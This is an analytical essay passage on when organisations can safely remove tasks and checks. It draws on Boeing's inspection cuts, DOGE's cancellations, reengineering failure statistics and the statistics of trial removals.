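A more practical approach is to treat a failed search for a task's purpose as evidence that the task is useless, and ask how strong that evidence is. Suppose a task has a 50% chance of being protective, and a careful search would find a protective task's purpose 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the task is useless rises to 83%. If a second search, equally good and independent of the first, also finds nothing, the chance rises to 96%. For example, the first search might be reading the old files, and the second asking the people who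 receive the task's output. In the earlier example, where a wrong removal cost eight times as much as a right one saved, the company needed to be 89% sure, so it would need both searches.

Knowing why a task was started isn't always enough either, because the task may have acquired a new use, and its current use matters more. If a fire officer had started using the bicycle book to see who was in the building, the end of rationing would have been a bad reason to drop it.

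### Boeing's inspections

In Boeing's factories, a mechanic did a job and an inspector then checked the work and signed it off. Gates (2019), in *Boeing revamps quality control*, reported that the company planned to eliminate thousands of these checks. It had just over 3,000 inspectors in the Seattle area and intended to cut about 450 posts that year and perhaps as many again in 2020. Mechanics would verify much of their own work. For some parts, inspectors would check one in every 100 or 1,000 instead of all.

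Some of Boeing's cuts to inspections were sensible. Mechanics joining the 787's wings to its body used to measure the gaps at 120 bolts with a feeler gauge and write the results in a ledger. A new electronic tool measured the gaps and recorded them automatically. Boeing kept inspecting every plane until its data showed few defects, then switched to occasional checks.

Boeing's general argument for removing inspections was weaker. Ernesto Gonzalez-Beltran, its vice president of quality, said that inspections were "at best 87 percent effective" at spotting defects. But if inspectors catch 87% of 1,000 defects, 130 get through. Without inspectors, all 1,000 get through, at least until a later test, so mechanics would have to make 87% fewer mistakes to match that result. By Boeing's figures, defects per plane fell 20% in 2018. Boeing said it was dropping inspections only where defects were already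 rare, which would make each lost inspection matter less.

Even the 20% figure was disputed. Inspectors told their union that managers had pressed them to have defects fixed without recording them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft makers, confirmed a complaint that staff had reworked faulty wiring without recording the work. Gonzalez-Beltran called such cases isolated. One inspector told Gates that "the defect has not gone away" and that people had just stopped documenting it.

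Boeing took its model from car manufacturing, where sampling works better because volumes are so much higher. In mid-2018 the company was building 52 of its 737s a month. For a part that appears once on each plane, checking one in 1,000 would mean one check every 19 months. (Many parts appear hundreds of times on a plane, and Boeing didn't say which parts would get which rate.)

One of the dropped checks was close to a Chesterton's fence, though inspectors still knew why it had been added. They told Gates that in some areas they no longer checked the bolts on a fixture for lifting fuselage panels by crane. Boeing had added that check more than a decade earlier, after a bolt gave way and the crane nearly dropped a panel on the ones below.

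The FAA objected for years to Boeing's handling of inspections. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *PSI Majority Staff Memorandum* (2024) describes a 2016 FAA request that Boeing correct a policy that let manufacturing staff accept certain tests without the authority to do so. Boeing blamed unclear wording and promised to fix it. In November 2017 the FAA wrote that replacing physical inspections with "verifications" based on data "is not acceptable", and Boeing again promised revisions. In May 2021 the FAA found that some manufacturing staff who now did inspections lacked the right training, and that Boeing had no process for deciding when a business reason justified removing a mandatory inspection.

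Boeing has since reversed much of this. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024) reports that the FAA said Boeing had corrected the problems identified in the 2021 letter. Boeing's quality staff now have to assess the risk before they hand an inspection to manufacturing staff, and somebody else has to approve the result. Elizabeth Lund, a senior Boeing executive, told accident investigators that the company had restored the inspections it had removed, and that it hadn't looked properly at all the risks when it removed them. A whistleblower believed that some processes still had no quality inspection. At some sites that make parts and sub-assemblies, staff could still inspect their own work, which the FAA acknowledged looked like a conflict of interest.

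It's unclear whether the cuts saved much. *Boeing Still Can’t Build Planes, Part 4⁹*, a hostile blog post, quotes a 2021 news report that Boeing had recalled some inspectors after the union won the right to review the removals using Boeing's own risk criteria. The union's experts found no gain in efficiency. This is weak evidence because the union was defending its members' jobs, but Boeing didn't answer the reporter's questions.

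A panel known as a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024 because somebody had closed it without its four securing bolts, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug* (2025). Boeing staff had opened the plug during assembly to allow a repair. That should have generated a removal record, which would have led to an inspection, but nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug. People often connect the blowout with the cuts described above, but Boeing still required this inspection. It depended on a piece of paperwork that might have looked like pure bureaucracy to someone searching for tasks to cut.

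The Senate memos don't identify an accident that any of the removed inspections would have prevented. The criticism is that Boeing removed inspections without a sound way to judge which ones it could safely drop, and did so again after the regulator objected.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office in January 2025. Elon Musk, who led it in practice until May, had talked of cutting $2 trillion from federal spending. By October 2025, DOGE claimed on its website to have saved $214 billion.

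Journalists who checked DOGE's claimed savings could confirm very little of them. In August 2025 Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and found that the government had recovered about $1.4 billion. The main problem was that DOGE calculated savings from each contract's ceiling, the most the government could ever spend under it. If an agency expects to spend only $30 million under a contract with a $100 million ceiling, cancelling it on the first day saves at most $30 million, but DOGE's method would record $100 million. In December the New York Times found that the 13 largest savings on DOGE's list were all wrong. The top two were for defence contracts that were still running.

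Some of the work DOGE cancelled surely wasn't useful, even if the figure for savings was low, but DOGE chose so quickly that it could hardly have known which. ProPublica reported that at the Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer used an AI model to label contracts "munchable" (suitable for cancellation). The program gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model wrongly valued some small contracts at $34 million. The engineer said that staff reviewed the list before cancelling anything and that nobody should simply act on his code. San Francisco's lawyers, by contrast, checked every result of their AI search before proposing any cuts.

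Several removals lasted only days. In February 2025 the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons dismissed as many as 350 people, according to the Associated Press, then withdrew all but 28 of the dismissals. The Energy Department gave a much lower total. The agriculture department tried to take back staff working on bird flu. Musk told the cabinet that DOGE had accidentally cancelled Ebola prevention "very briefly" and restored it at once, but officials told the Washington Post that much of the work hadn't resumed. Musk's rule for engineers accepts that some deletions will be reversed, but it is poorly suited to epidemics.

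Most of these cases cut staff but left the tasks in place. The clearest example is the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. It pushed out hundreds of employees and planned to end many leases. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the agency was asking those employees to come back after what amounted to seven months of paid leave. The government had stayed in dozens of the buildings whose leases were supposed to end, in some cases at a higher cost. The agency could have done without the employees if it had emptied the buildings first.

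The same campaign also created work. From February, federal employees had to send a weekly email listing five things they had done. The government's personnel office dropped the requirement in August.

### Reengineering and the 70% figure

Writers often claim that 70% of reengineering projects failed. *Multiple personalities* (Pruijt, 1998) traces a figure of 50% to 70% to *Reengineering the Corporation*, by Hammer and the consultant James Champy. They called it an "unscientific estimate" of the share of companies that didn't get the dramatic results they had intended. A company that aimed to halve its costs but cut them by only 20% would count as a failure. Hammer complained in 1995 that people had turned a description into a law, and wrote that reengineering had no inherent failure rate.

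The claim attached to the figure became more severe as people repeated it, changing from projects falling short of an ambitious target to projects making things worse. Art Kleiner wrote in strategy+business' *Revisiting Reengineering* that studies in the early 1990s had established that 70% or more of projects "actually made things worse", but he didn't name the studies.

Better evidence comes from a 1994 survey by CSC Index, Champy's consulting firm, in which the results of 67% of 99 completed projects were rated mediocre, marginal or failed. The survey at least counted real projects, and a firm that sold reengineering had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. But "mediocre" is a broad category, and the survey doesn't separate projects that removed the wrong tasks from those that had a bad computer system or ran out of money.

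Thomas Davenport, another founder of reengineering and co-author of *The New Industrial Engineering*, became one of its best-known critics. In 1995 he wrote "The Fad That Forgot People" for the magazine Fast Company. He told Kleiner that he had realised what was happening at Pacific Bell, a telephone company, around 1994. The company announced that reengineering would eliminate 10,000 jobs, although its process designs were nowhere near complete enough to show which tasks would disappear or how many people the remaining work would need.

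Pruijt, relying on an earlier account, describes a subtler mistake at the delivery company UPS. UPS redesigned its rounds to make them faster and supervised drivers more closely. It then found that customers cared less about delivery by 10:30 than about talking to the drivers, who had also been its best advertisement. A process chart would have shown those conversations as delay. UPS then hired more drivers and gave them more time.

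Hammer insisted that reengineering was all or nothing, which probably made such mistakes harder to fix. Kleiner compared a new process to a computer program and pointed out that programmers spend about half their time removing errors. A company that has promised dramatic results and switches to a new process all at once has little time to remove errors and some reason to pretend they aren't there.

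### Why a trial can mislead

A trial removal seems to be the obvious precaution, and for ordinary tasks it's a good one. If a problem occurs in one case out of 50, a trial of 2,000 cases will almost certainly reveal it. For rare problems the arithmetic is discouraging. The chance of seeing no problem in *n* cases, when each case has probability *p* of a problem, is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a problem occurs once in 10,000 cases, there is about an 82% chance that it won't occur in a trial of 2,000 cases. The organisation would need about 30,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

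| How often the problem occurs | Chance that 2,000 cases show none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98% |

A trial without trouble is therefore weak evidence about a rare harm. If a manager sees a 50% chance that a check prevents a problem that would otherwise occur once in 10,000 cases, 2,000 cases without trouble should raise the chance that the check is useless from 50% to only 55%. The unsuccessful search of the files raised it to 83%, and probably cost less.

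Testing more cases doesn't reveal harm that appears only after the trial ends. The Alaska Airlines door plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch over many flights before it came off, and a routine check before take-off wouldn't have revealed the movement. A trial that ended after the first week of flights would have appeared successful.

Removing a check can also remove the means of measuring the problems it was meant to catch. If inspectors are the people who record defects, recorded defects will fall when the inspectors leave, whatever happens to the real number. During a trial, people may also behave unusually well because they know somebody is watching, or they may quietly go on doing the task. If a clerk still glances at each invoice out of habit, the official check will look unnecessary until the clerk retires.

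Old records often contain far more cases than a trial could. A company that has checked 60,000 items can count what the check caught without exposing anyone to a new risk.

### Removing a task more safely

Suppose a factory inspects 20,000 pumps a year at $20 each. Over three years, the inspections caught six dangerous faults, each of which would have cost $500,000. That is one fault per 10,000 pumps, so inspection saves an average of $50 a pump and the factory should keep it. But two of the inspector's twelve checks caught all six faults, and dropping the other ten would save $15 a pump, or $300,000 a year.

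The factory can't tell from its records whether dropping the ten checks is safe. They caught nothing dangerous in 60,000 pumps, but they could still guard against a fault that occurs once in 20,000. Preventing that fault would be worth $25 a pump, more than the factory would save by dropping the checks. The factory has to estimate the rare harm separately, by asking an engineer what dangerous fault each check could catch and whether a later test would catch it anyway. For example, a check on a pressure seal might catch such a fault, while a check on the paint probably wouldn't.

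The factory could then drop the paint check on one model before the others and still inspect one pump in 20 in full, so it would continue to collect some measurements. Removing work in stages also limits the damage from an unforeseen mistake.

The person who watches for the loss should preferably not benefit from the saving. The head of warranty claims would be a better choice than the production manager, and should have the authority to restart the check without having to persuade anyone first. At Boeing, the vice president who received the FAA's letters in 2017 was also in charge of removing inspections.

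The review date should depend on the number of cases as well as the calendar. At 20,000 pumps a year, the factory needs 18 months to make the 30,000 that would probably reveal a one-in-10,000 problem. Until then it should keep the instructions, the gauges and a few people who know how to use them.

When removing tasks causes problems, restoring all of them isn't necessarily right. In *Chesterton's Missing Fence*, jasoncrawford reverses Chesterton's rule, arguing that people should find out why a fence was removed before they put it back. Boeing had a good reason to stop inspecting every gap measurement on the 787, and bringing that inspection back because other removals went badly would waste the inspectors' time.

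These precautions cost money, and for most tasks they would be excessive. Stopping a newsletter, for example, doesn't require an engineer's opinion. The precautions are worth taking when removing a necessary task could do serious harm before anyone noticed.

### Is removal harder to undo than automation?

Restarting a dropped task can be harder than people often assume, especially after a long gap. An analyst who stopped writing a sales report in March can probably write one in June. After three years, the analyst may have left and the database may have changed.

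Boeing's experience shows how skills disappear even when the work continues in some form. An FAA official told accident investigators that the regulator hadn't minded who did the inspections, but that the people newly assigned to them were less skilled than their predecessors. Hiring doesn't fix this immediately. Boeing had 20% more quality inspectors in its commercial aircraft business than in 2019, and still concluded after the door plug accident that it needed more inspections (Boeing, 2024).

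Some losses from removing a task are permanent, even if the task is later restored. In February 2025 DOGE cancelled dozens of education research contracts, including some for studies that follow the same students for years. A later government can pay for new interviews, but once students who were 16 in 2025 have turned 18, it can't find out what they thought at 16 by interviewing them at that age. Restoring certain inspections at Boeing also did nothing for the planes that had already left the factory without them.

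Automation has its own ways of becoming permanent.

| | After removing a task | After automating it |
|---|---|---|
| People who can do it by hand | They leave or lose practice | They leave or lose practice |
| Records | They have a gap | They continue, but may contain the machine's errors |
| Users of the output | They find a substitute or do without | They often come to rely on it more |
| Work needed to go back | Hiring, training and rebuilding the records | The same hiring and training, plus replacing the output in every system that uses it |

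Suppose an AI agent takes over a monthly inventory forecast and starts producing it daily because the extra forecasts cost almost nothing. Two years later, the purchasing software uses the forecast to order parts, a supplier plans its shifts around it, and the company uses it to calculate bonuses. Turning off the agent would now disrupt all three, and the last person who made the forecast by hand has left. If the company had dropped the forecast instead, nothing could have come to depend on it.

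Automation keeps the output coming, so it is safer than removal when a gap would do harm. The task can still be removed later, although this gets harder as other systems come to depend on the output. Removal is easier to reverse early on, while the staff who did the task are still there and somebody is likely to complain. But if the task prevented harm, the complaint may come only after the harm has occurred.

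An organisation can pay to keep the ability to do a task it has removed. If having two people practise the task on a small sample costs $30,000 a year, and rebuilding the task from nothing would cost $400,000, the practice is worth paying for as long as the chance of needing the task back is more than 7.5% a year. The chance is far lower for a report nobody reads, so the organisation can let that skill go.
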